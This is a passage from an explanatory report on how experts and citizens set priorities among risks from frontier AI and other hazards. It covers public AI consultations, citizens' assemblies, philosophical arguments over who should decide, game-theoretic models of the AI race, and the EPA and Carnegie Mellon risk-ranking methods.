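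The Asteroid Initiative ended in 2017, and NASA has not held another forum of this kind. Kessler says NASA's experts still value the exercise, and he does not blame bad results. He says it needed a budget, support from the top, a formal mandate to work with outsiders, and someone inside the agency willing to take the blame if it went wrong. His programme had all four, but most agencies leave dealing with the public to a communications office that mainly sends information out. Mahmud Farooque, who coordinated ECAST, says other federal agencies have since paid for much larger forums but have not used them to make decisions. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since ECAST had offered a pilot for under $200,000.

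### A thousand Americans rank statements about AI

No government has yet consulted the public on AI the way NASA did on its asteroid mission, but companies, universities and civic groups have held many public consultations on AI since 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public input on technology, came closest to a lay ranking of AI risks. For its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans went online in June 2023 to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They saw two endings at a time and picked the better one. The organisers supplied 92 of the 136 endings, and participants supplied the other 44.

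The highest score, 67, went to the view that people should understand AI fully and not rely too much on what they don't understand. Sufficient regulation came second, at 66. Getting rid of regulation and letting AI "run wild" came last. Among specific risks, misuse, including disinformation, hate speech and help with violence, ranked highest. The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk.

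The format may explain much of that conclusion. One of the top five endings was that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people". Hardly anyone could vote against that, whereas a statement about one specific danger loses whenever the voter is worried about a different one. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, giving as an example the view that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. Most participants heard no experts and discussed nothing, so this was closer to a poll than to a deliberation. Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI, which had promised to consider the results and respond. One said that ChatGPT could weaken people's ability to form their own opinions, and that she saw this happening to herself.

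### Agreement that fades with detail

OpenAI also funded ten experiments in public input. One of them, *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), gathered about 1,000 volunteers in three groups, who voted on each other's statements online. In the international group, 52% worked in or around AI and about 65% were men, so it did not represent the general public. When this group discussed broad priorities for governing AI, at least 70% agreed on 307 of 389 statements. A youth group discussed the harder question of whether an AI should adapt its answers on subjects such as women's rights to local law and culture, and reached 70% agreement on only 2 of 51 statements. Differences between the groups may explain part of this gap, but Devine and colleagues think that people often stop agreeing about AI when a decision becomes specific. Setting priorities is a highly specific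 decision, because something has to be ranked last.

For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected principles for a chatbot's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans and trained an experimental model on them. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on ordinary tasks. This is the clearest case of citizens' views changing an AI system, but the citizens were choosing how a chatbot should behave, not which disasters to prevent first.

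Meta's exercises were closer to proper deliberation, but companies naturally ask about the products they are about to sell. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a deliberative poll that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran for Meta in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how AI chatbots should behave, and majorities accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, provided that users know about it. Meta later backed two more polls, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians, on privacy and user control in wearable AI devices (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*). In November 2025, Stanford held a forum for several companies at which 503 people in the United States and India discussed how to develop and deploy AI agents, which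 are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

### Colorado's law and a Swiss assembly

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's national deliberative poll in October 2025 was about Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, along with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not deliberate. Participants considered, among other things, how much legal responsibility should fall on developers and on the companies that use their systems. The law does not deal with generative AI, so the poll could not have covered risks from frontier models. The poll's effect on policy was also uncertain from the start, since Government Technology reported that legislators had already put off enforcement from February to June 2026 amid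 disputes about the rules.

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 is the only one of these exercises in which citizens met in person for several days and set their own agenda. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. In response, 734 people answered a survey, 177 volunteered and 40 took part over two weekends. The participants heard from experts and politicians, identified eight groups of issues, narrowed them to five and approved 20 proposals.

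They wanted a federal AI office, steady public funding for research, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime. They also proposed a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs and theatre so that people keep meeting each other. By the end, they viewed AI more favourably on average.

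None of the assembly's 20 proposals deals with losing control of a powerful model or with AI-assisted weapons. Yet in the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were worried about jobs. About 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. In its opening statement, the assembly did call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on decisions that AI systems make by themselves.

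The members may have decided that the danger was exaggerated, or that Switzerland could do little about models built in California. Perhaps they heard little about the danger. The main expert was a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly, and the discussion with politicians was about digital sovereignty, governance, data security and regulation. The proposals list EPFL as a suitable recipient of research money. Members rated the organisers as very neutral, and they may have been, but an organisation that builds AI is an awkward choice to host a debate about whether AI is too dangerous. Swiss authorities had not promised to act on the result, and the centre describes the proposals as a basis for later discussion.

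### How citizens' priorities compare with experts'

Lay people and specialists mostly agree about misuse. The most common worry among the Swiss respondents was hacking and other malicious uses (81%), followed by deepfakes and disinformation (77%). In the experts' Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, with disinformation close behind.

Lay groups and experts differ most on dependence. Overreliance came first in the American vote, and the Swiss assembly wanted to protect young people from dependence on AI. The Delphi experts ranked overreliance near the bottom on severity, though higher among their personal concerns. Much of this gap comes from what each group was counting. A slow loss of people's ability to think for themselves has no obvious death toll, so it is easy to underrate on a scale with a million deaths at the top. People can also observe this loss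 in themselves, which makes their testimony more useful here than on pathogens.

Experts, however, worry a lot about races between companies and about AI concentrating power in a few hands. Neither appears in the Swiss proposals. Someone who uses a chatbot at work sees the tool but not the pressure on the company that made it, so a panel would probably need an expert to point out this kind of danger.

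### The ranking nobody has asked for

None of these panels had to rank catastrophic risks from frontier AI against each other. Their results therefore cannot show whether informed citizens would spend money on preventing an engineered pandemic before helping people who lose their jobs, how much extra weight citizens would give to a disaster that society might not survive, or whether a second panel would agree with the first. Both advocates and critics of lay deliberation are guessing about these questions.

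NASA's ballot would be a good model for measuring how much extra weight people give to large disasters. Organisers could describe the deadlier risk A and the likelier risk B, and ask which to reduce first if the cost is the same. They could then lower the probability of risk A step by step from 0.6% and record where each person switches to risk B. The switching point would show how much extra weight that person gives to the deadlier risk. Anyone who never switches is ignoring the probability. Because answers about extinction depend so much on wording, half of the panel should get a briefing that mentions future generations and half should not, and each half should vote before hearing from the other.

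## Arguments over who should decide which risks come first

A ballot on risks A and B would show how informed citizens weigh a bigger disaster against a more likely one, but not whether a government should follow their answer. People could accept all the evidence about panels and forecasters and still disagree about whether experts or citizens have the better right to decide.

### The case for experts

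People who want experts to set the priorities usually rely on four premises:

1. Which risk should come first depends mostly on facts, such as how likely each disaster is.
2. Experts know those facts better than other people do.
3. Some mistakes about frontier AI would be irreversible, so the people least likely to make them should decide.
4. Some of the evidence is too dangerous to share with a panel of strangers.

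The ranking depends on facts more in some cases than in others. With risks A and B, values affected the order mainly when p was in a middle range. Estimates of AI catastrophe cover most of that range, so the premise is weakest in the cases people argue about most.

The persuasion tournament gives decent evidence that experts know the facts better, since untrained members of the public did far worse in it. But the philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He imagines replying to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon who knows more about a patient's heart than the patient does still needs consent to operate.

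Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that voters who choose badly impose the result on everyone else, and that people have a right not to live under incompetent decisions, much as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence. This is a strong objection to settling AI policy by opinion poll, but it is weaker against a mini-public, whose members have at least heard the evidence.

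The strongest argument for letting experts decide may be that some disasters are irreversible. Voters can usually remove a government whose policy has failed, but they can't do so after human extinction. However, this favours experts only if they make fewer mistakes about such disasters than the public, and nobody can check their estimates against outcomes. Irreversibility is also a reason to ask for people's consent beforehand, because they can't undo the decision later. Delay can do irreversible harm too, since people can die while waiting for a cure.

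Experts don't always agree on which information is too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 an American biosecurity board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later it changed its mind and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing a revised version of the more controversial paper. A panel that ranks engineered pathogens against job losses needs to know how likely an attack is, but not how to make the pathogen. Without those details, though, its members must take the experts' word for the probability. They can't easily look for weak arguments, which was the most useful thing the Cambridge board did.

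### The case for citizens

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. Priorities depend on values, such as how much risk is worth bearing for a benefit.
2. The people who would suffer the harm should have a say.
3. Experts have interests and blind spots.
4. Rules do not last if the public has not consented to them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recently made a value judgement when he said that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers (quoted in Austin 2026, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*). His knowledge of AI helps him predict the bad things but gives him no special insight into whether other people should put up with them. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place.

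Elected politicians have a mandate to judge values, and voters can remove them. Advocates who want a randomly chosen panel to set priorities instead therefore have to show that legislators are failing at this job, for example because they depend on donors or have no time to study the question.

The principle that people should have a say in what affects them is attractive but hard to apply to frontier AI. An engineered pandemic could kill people anywhere, so an American assembly would leave out about 96% of those at risk. Future generations can't attend at all, so someone would have to speak for them without being chosen by them.

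Experts have interests and blind spots, as the makers of the Shuttle's engines and the scientists at Asilomar showed. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas want a worldwide citizens' assembly to replace OpenAI's appointed board or sit alongside it, according to Democracy Without Borders. But citizens have blind spots too. The Swiss assembly made no proposal about losing control of a powerful model, though most people in the survey behind it were worried about that. Experts' interests and blind spots are a better reason to have citizens check the experts' work than to replace the experts.

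The claim about consent is too strong. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that AI rules made without public participation will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. A backlash can defeat a policy, as in 2018, when the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests. But the British parliament abolished hanging for murder in 1965, and the abolition lasted even though most of the public supported the death penalty for decades afterwards. A panel's consent does not guarantee that a policy will last, either. Most of the Korean panel wanted less reliance on nuclear power, but the next president reversed that policy.

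### Three reasons to involve the public

Daniel Fiorino, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, distinguished substantive, normative and instrumental arguments for lay participation in *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990). The substantive argument is that lay people notice things experts miss, so decisions improve. The normative argument is that citizens have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, whether or not the decisions improve. The instrumental argument is that participation makes people trust and accept the decision.

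These reasons can support different choices. If the aim is better decisions, a government should stop holding panels when they make decisions worse. If people have a right to take part, it should keep holding them even if some accuracy is lost, and the panels need real power. But if the aim is only trust, a panel succeeds whenever the public accepts the outcome, even a bad one. A company that cares only about trust therefore has good reason to consult people but little reason to change its plans in response.

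Fiorino therefore judged procedures by whether they let ordinary people share in the decision, discuss it face to face over time, and deal with officials and experts on fairly equal terms. Most consultations that AI companies have run would fail the first test, because the companies kept the decision for themselves. *Megaprojects and Risk*, a book about large construction projects, supports participation on both substantive and normative grounds, but adds that better information is not enough unless institutions also hold decision-makers to account.

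### Sunstein's case for cost-benefit analysis

Cass Sunstein thinks the remedy for public fear is expert cost-benefit analysis. An agency estimates how many deaths a rule would prevent, multiplies that number by a dollar value per life, and compares the total with the rule's cost. American agencies use a value of more than $10 million, which they derive largely from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Sunstein argues in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that this analysis makes officials consider what a frightened public tends to overlook, including new dangers that the rule itself creates. He considers this compatible with democracy because he thinks a government should respond to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes.

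*Fear of Democracy* (2006), by Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and colleagues, replied to Cass Sunstein that mistaken fears are hard to separate from values. In their research, people who disliked inequality tended to think industry and nuclear power were dangerous, while people who prized individual freedom tended to think them safe. They concluded that an agency that dismisses a fear as a mistake may also dismiss the value behind it. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that values don't deserve this respect when they work by distorting beliefs about facts.

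Sunstein seems right about someone who opposes reactors only because they believe an inflated death toll, since the correct figure ought to change that person's mind. He is less convincing about someone who knows the figure and still doesn't want to depend on a power company for safety. Neither a poll nor a cost-benefit analysis distinguishes these two people very well, but a few days of discussion might.

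In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling object to cost-benefit analysis because it puts a price on life and discounts future harms, counting them for less than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a million deaths a century from now count for about as much as 7,600 deaths today. Discounting this steep makes the method a poor guide to risks that may take decades to appear.

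Cost-benefit analysis also needs a usable probability. Sunstein's *The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (2002) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a rule on arsenic in drinking water could save anywhere from 0 to 112 lives a year, with benefits between nothing and $560 million. The rule cost about $200 million a year, so the analysis could not settle whether it was worthwhile. Toxicologists have studied arsenic for far longer than anyone has studied frontier AI. For disasters to which nobody can assign a probability, Sunstein himself accepts in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that governments may guard against the worst case, provided that the precautions don't cost too much. Cost-benefit analysis can't determine how much is too much, because that is a judgement about tolerability.

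### Whether diversity beats ability

Landemore's version of the claim that citizens improve decisions is unusually bold. She relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 with the slogan "diversity trumps ability". She writes that, under the right conditions, people who think differently will do better than "a bunch of Einsteins" (quoted in Romaniega 2023, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*).

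Hong and Page imagined problem solvers looking for the best of several options. Each solver improves on some options and gets stuck on others. In a group they take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find anything better. Romaniega gives an example with four options and three solvers:

| Starting option (value) | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
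|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.25) | b | a | b |
| b (0.5) | b | c | b |
| c (0.75) | d | c | c |
| d (1) | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Solver 1 is the best individual. But if the group starts at option a, solver 1 moves it to b, solver 2 moves it to c, and solver 1 then moves it to d, the best option. A team of copies of solver 1 would stop at b.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem proves almost nothing. Her example has six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a random group, which will almost certainly include all six. Another 10,000 throws create a large pool, whose best fifty members will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. By assumption, fifty copies do no better than one, so the theorem compares all the solvers with just one of them. Thompson adds that ten copies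 of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would divide the work.

This objection is correct, so Landemore can't use the theorem to show that random citizens beat a varied team of experts. But Romaniega goes too far when he says that, in his example, a group without solver 1 cannot outperform solver 1. Solvers 2 and 3 are each weaker than solver 1 but have different skills, and together they reach c from a, b or c, and d from d, which gives an average of 0.81 against solver 1's 0.75.

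Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Each solver searched a ring of 2,000 points for the highest value, using three step sizes between 1 and 20. A group of ten random solvers did better than a group of the ten best individuals. Thompson got the same result but attributed it to randomness, because groups she built for maximum diversity did worse than typical random groups.

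The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the measure of diversity was at fault, because it compared the solvers' numbers position by position. A group could therefore score highly by using the same few step sizes in different orders. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, accept his finding that the number of different step sizes explains most of the benefit. Thompson's published lists fit this explanation, since her ten best solvers used only 10 different step sizes and the ten random ones used 19. Hankins and colleagues also added misunderstandings between team members to the model, and diverse teams still tended to win.

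Even so, the model doesn't fit the choice of AI priorities well. Hankins and colleagues acknowledge that all its solvers agree on how good each option is, whereas people who rank AI risks disagree about that. Hong and Page's solvers also never make an answer worse, as real people often do. Romaniega adds that, under the theorem's assumptions, the members of a large enough random group always all agree on the best answer. But four in ten members of the Korean panel disagreed with the panel's decision.

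*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites findings that diversity matters more when a group estimates a quantity, and ability matters more for hard technical problems. These findings are a good reason to put epidemiologists and power engineers on an AI panel alongside computer scientists. NASA's forums are better evidence than any theorem for the value of lay members, because participants raised 18 kinds of objection that were not in their briefing.

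### Is the study of extinction undemocratic?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp directed many of the same complaints at researchers who study human extinction. They argued that the field depends on a "techno-utopian approach", which values above all the vast and technologically advanced future that humanity might have. Most people don't share this outlook, yet it affects what counts as an existential catastrophe. If the term means losing humanity's long-term potential, a comfortable world that never advances any further might qualify, while a disaster that kills billions but allows a full recovery does not.

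Cremer and Kemp also worried that someone who believes the whole future is at stake could justify extreme measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, had discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop one person from destroying civilisation. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study how extinction could happen separately from how bad it would be, to recruit more varied colleagues, and to put policy recommendations through a democratic process. They reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, partly for fear of losing funding.

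One argument for letting researchers choose which risks to study is that they don't govern anyone. Nobody votes on which volcanoes geologists should study, and a small group may notice a danger before the public does. This argument is reasonable for the research itself, but it is less convincing when the same few foundations pay for the research, the policy advice and some of the advisers.

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman give a stronger answer in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without any unusual ethics. As a rough calculation, if the United States values each of its 340 million residents' lives at $10 million, then cutting the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $3.4 trillion, even without counting future generations. Thornley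 and Shulman also accept part of Cremer and Kemp's complaint, since they think democratic governments should not impose extreme costs on the living for the sake of the distant future.

A shift in public opinion also weakens the charge. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording, and respondents may have been worried about jobs or electricity bills rather than extinction. But it is now hard to argue that only a small sect wants more caution. Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the definitions is still a good one, because a definition can settle a ranking before anyone votes on it.

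### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a global assembly on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). Patel and Wilson made a similar case in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025). In September 2026, Landemore and Tang added an argument from game theory.

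Landemore and Tang were responding to an apparent change of heart in the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised outside evaluators continuing access to the company's systems, similar to an employee's. Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang think the companies still can't slow down, because each fears its rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. American labs also use the race between countries as an excuse, answering proposals for binding rules by saying that China would win.

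Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing pays best whatever the others do. Landemore and Tang say it is closer to a stag hunt, a game that takes its name from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will. The following made-up payoffs show how this works for a lab with one rival:

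| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing down is better when q is above two-thirds. If five rivals must all slow down and they decide independently, the lab needs to be about 92% sure of each one. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing while the rival slows down would be worth more than 4, so racing would be better however sure the lab was that its rival would slow down.

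Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than a world authority to force them. Assurance requires verification and a witness everyone believes. The evaluators could do the verifying, since they would see whether a lab was keeping to the agreed pace, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs engage. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

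Whether the race is a stag hunt depends on how dangerous the players think it is. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4, and that racing alone is worth 5 to the winner if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. Slowing down together is then better than racing alone only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. If the winner counts a catastrophe as −100, the threshold falls to about 1%. According to Hendrix, President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A player who believes that is in a prisoner's dilemma, and a trusted witness would not change his mind. Better evidence about the risk might, and that would have to come from experts.

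### Speed, authority and expertise

Landemore has conceded that time is short. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she wrote that a full set of national assemblies leading to a global one would be the right approach if the world had a few years. Because it may not, she proposed starting with a consultation through chatbots, which could produce a draft statement of principles within months. Online discussions between people would follow, then assemblies and referendums if time allowed. She considered the United Nations the natural host of the final global assembly.

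One problem with the fast version is that AI companies would be running a consultation on how to restrain themselves. Landemore also cites The Economist's finding that chatbots' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, so a chatbot's summary of world opinion could be quite distorted.

A national assembly can move faster than a global one. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about scam advertisements that used AI fakes. Tang describes how 447 of the respondents then met at tables of ten, where members had to persuade the other nine before an idea could advance. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law that summer. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* treats some slowness as an advantage, because it gives people time to reach decisions that others will accept. Slow deliberation works for general rules but not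 for a decision about a model due for release next week.

Giving an assembly authority is a harder problem. Landemore compares the principles she hopes for to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. She suggests that countries or companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. But only governments and companies could impose those penalties, so an assembly independent of them may be easier to trust but couldn't force them to act.

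A global assembly's membership could also cause trouble. In an assembly of 100 people in proportion to world population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and 4 American. That is fair to humanity, but it is hard to imagine an American president accepting such an assembly as a judge of American companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises a different objection, arguing that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to temporary assemblies and more to enduring publics. A political party or trade union, for example, can still put pressure on a government years after an assembly has disbanded.

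The objection about expertise is easier to answer, because the evaluators would do the technical work. The assembly would still depend on what the evaluators told it, so it would help if the assembly, rather than the labs, chose them.

### Four possible jobs for an assembly

Much of this disagreement becomes easier to manage once people specify what an assembly would do. Xiyue (2026), in the August blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, considers four possible jobs: stating what society values and how much risk it will bear, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing the response to an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly.

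Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to judging values and reviewing conduct, but should not diagnose incidents. If a model has broken into another company's computers, someone must work out how within hours, and an assembly takes weeks. Citizens could understand the basics, but the work needs specialists, and sharing the details with a large group could help the next attacker.

For emergencies, Xiyue suggests that an assembly help set limits in advance and leave officials to act within them. This seems the most useful of the ideas, and it could apply to the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act. Citizens could consider how strong the evidence for a halt should be, how long a halt should last without a court's approval, and whether hospitals that rely on the model should keep access. They could do this without reading code, though they would need engineers to explain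 what a halt would do.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes giving citizens a narrower choice. A council of 100 people would spend three months learning about AI and then select three "constitutions", the documents that set out how a model should behave. Selecting constitutions instead of drafting them saves time and avoids badly written rules. But the candidates would come partly from the frontier labs, so the council could not choose a principle that every drafter had left out. Landemore and Tang's assembly would have a much bigger job, since the right pace depends on both how dangerous the next model is and how much danger people will accept.

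Diagnosis is also harder to separate from values than Xiyue's list suggests. Engineers who investigate a break-in have to decide how serious it was, and that depends partly on which harms they care about. An assembly could reduce this problem by defining the categories beforehand. Reviewing conduct is difficult too, because people who know that a decision ended badly tend to think the danger was obvious. A review panel should therefore see what officials knew at the time, which may include secrets. If an earlier assembly had written down the limits, the panel could check whether officials stayed within them, and would have less need to guess what they should have foreseen.

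## Risk ranking by experts and citizens together

If experts and citizens each do part of a risk ranking, someone still has to combine their work into one ordered list. American environmental officials have been trying to make such lists since the 1980s, at first without citizens. In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 problems, including hazardous waste and global warming, and published the results as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

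### Seventy-five officials and 31 problems

The staff compared the problems on four kinds of harm: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare", which covers things like crops and buildings. They ranked the problems separately for each kind, so they did not have to weigh cancers against damage to a lake, for example. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a later review by outside experts, reports that the staff counted only the risk that remained after existing controls and relied heavily on professional judgement because the data were incomplete.

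Indoor air pollution, radon, global warming and damage to the ozone layer ranked among the biggest risks, but most of the EPA's money went elsewhere. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that hazardous waste sites received a lot of attention and money although the staff thought them a fairly low risk. The EPA's spending matched public opinion much better than it matched the staff's ranking. Polls at the time found people very worried about chemical waste but not very worried about indoor air or global warming.

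The staff look far-sighted on global warming today. But their ranking did not prove that the EPA was wasting money on waste sites, since a risk can be low because an agency spends so much on controlling it. Similarly, a beach may have few drownings because it has lifeguards, which is no reason to remove them. The staff made a similar point in their report.

The EPA could not freely have moved the money, because it worked under about a dozen separate laws that left it little room to compare one problem with another. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blamed political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data.

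### What the scientists and the states changed

In 1989 the EPA's new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the staff's work. The board's committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers supported comparing risks, but recommended that the EPA put its effort where it could reduce risk the most, which is not always where the risk is largest. It also told the EPA to treat damage to ecosystems as seriously as damage to human health. This second recommendation is a value judgement that the committee had no special authority to make, though many people would agree with it.

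The board admitted that science could never fully replace subjective judgement, and it wanted lay people to take part in future rankings. Richard Minard, who had directed Vermont's ranking project, writes in Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* (1996) that federal officials largely ignored this advice but the states were keener. Washington, Colorado and Pennsylvania had started projects by 1988, and about 50 state, regional and national panels eventually followed the EPA's example.

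Vermont went furthest in asking the public what counts as a risk. Its organisers held 11 public forums and collected more than 400 survey responses about which environmental problems people objected to and why. A committee of volunteers turned the answers into seven criteria for judging harm to quality of life, including the state's economy, the beauty of its landscape, peace of mind and the interests of future generations. Vermont was also the first to count fairness separately, and members found it surprisingly easy to apply. Economic damage was harder to assess, and the economists were seldom willing to add up the total for a problem because they could not put a figure on so much of it. Washington and Colorado also threw out or played down most of their economic estimates, partly for fear that a dollar figure would draw attention away from everything else.

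The effect on policy was mixed. Washington's Department of Ecology used its ranking to decide where budget cuts would do the least harm, which was better than cutting every programme equally. Minard says the projects made staff better informed and built coalitions among people who had expected to disagree, but nobody had measured whether this improved the environment. He helped run the projects and says he advocates for them.

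### The values inside a number

Critics called the early EPA rankings undemocratic, partly because a risk estimate can contain an unstated value judgement. Fischhoff (2013), in *Setting Priorities among Risks*, gives the example of "risk of death", which can mean either the chance of dying early or the number of years of life lost. Suppose one pollutant kills 1,000 people a year at about age 80, when they would have had about 9 years left, and another kills 300 people a year at about age 20, with about 58 years left. The first causes more deaths, but the second causes a greater loss of years of life (17,400 against 9,000). Toxicology can't determine which measure to use, so an official who picks one is making a value judgement that largely decides the ranking.

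Choosing what goes on the list involves values too. In an example from a National Academies report, an assessor could study dioxins, a narrow class of compounds, or the thousands of organochlorines, which would in effect mean judging chlorine itself. Fischhoff thinks a common measure will obscure such choices unless a credible public process has adopted it. This standard is reasonable, but the EPA's 75 officials did not meet it, though they were probably more careful about the facts than most of their critics.

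### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

In the 1990s Fischhoff, Granger Morgan, Keith Florig and others at Carnegie Mellon University began designing a better procedure, which they published in 2001 as the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks. In this method, experts describe the risks and lay people rank them.

The experts first decide how to divide the field into separate risks. Sessions usually cover 6 to 14 risks, because more would confuse people. The experts then choose the attributes used to describe every risk, such as deaths per year, the most deaths in one event, how much control people have over their exposure, and how well scientists understand the danger. Lay people influence this choice indirectly. For the version that covers ecological risks, Willis, DeKay and colleagues collected 39 candidate attributes and had 125 lay people rate 83 hazards on them to find out which attributes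 affected how risky a hazard seemed (*Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, 2005).

For each risk, the experts write a summary sheet of about four pages. The first page has a table of the risk's attributes, in the same order on every sheet, with low, best and high estimates where the data allow. The other pages explain how the harm happens, who is exposed and what people are already doing about it. The team tests the sheets on readers and revises them.

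Morgan, DeKay and Fischbeck, in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, describe the groups that use the sheets as similar to juries. A session takes most of a day:

1. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks by overall concern. The researchers call this the holistic ranking.
2. Each participant says how much each attribute matters, and the organisers calculate the ranking that those answers imply.
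3. Participants compare the two rankings, think about why they differ and revise their own.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each participant makes a final ranking in private and is free to depart from the group's.

A simple way to do the calculation in step 2 is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where each v is how bad the risk is on one attribute, scaled so that the worst risk on the list gets 1, and each w is the weight that the participant gives to that attribute. The weights add up to 1.

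Risk A, as before, has a 0.3% chance of causing 10 million deaths, and risk B has a 60% chance of causing 100,000. On expected deaths, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. On the most deaths in one event, A scores 1 and B scores 0.01. A comes first for anyone who gives the worst case more than about 34% of the weight. If the chance of A were one in a trillion, A would still come first for anyone who gave the worst case slightly more than half. Such a person has stopped paying attention to probability, perhaps without meaning to. Step 3 is useful because it gives people a chance to notice this. A participant may also decide that the calculated ranking is silly and realise that the weights left out something important.

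### Tests on a school, a county and a country

The team first tried the method on Centerville Middle School, a fictional school with 22 risks to its pupils' health and safety. The 218 participants in the main study were all professional risk managers. Willis, DeKay and colleagues then asked 23 lay people to rank 10 hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, using 20 attributes that included harm to the environment (*Ecological Risk Ranking*, 2004). In a 2012 project, 26 lay people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica ranked 10 real dangers to the United States. Russell Lundberg describes it in a dissertation published by RAND.

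The researchers measured agreement by correlating each participant's ranking with every other participant's. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Test | Participants | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | 218 risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| County | 23 lay people | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| United States (three groups) | 26 lay people | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

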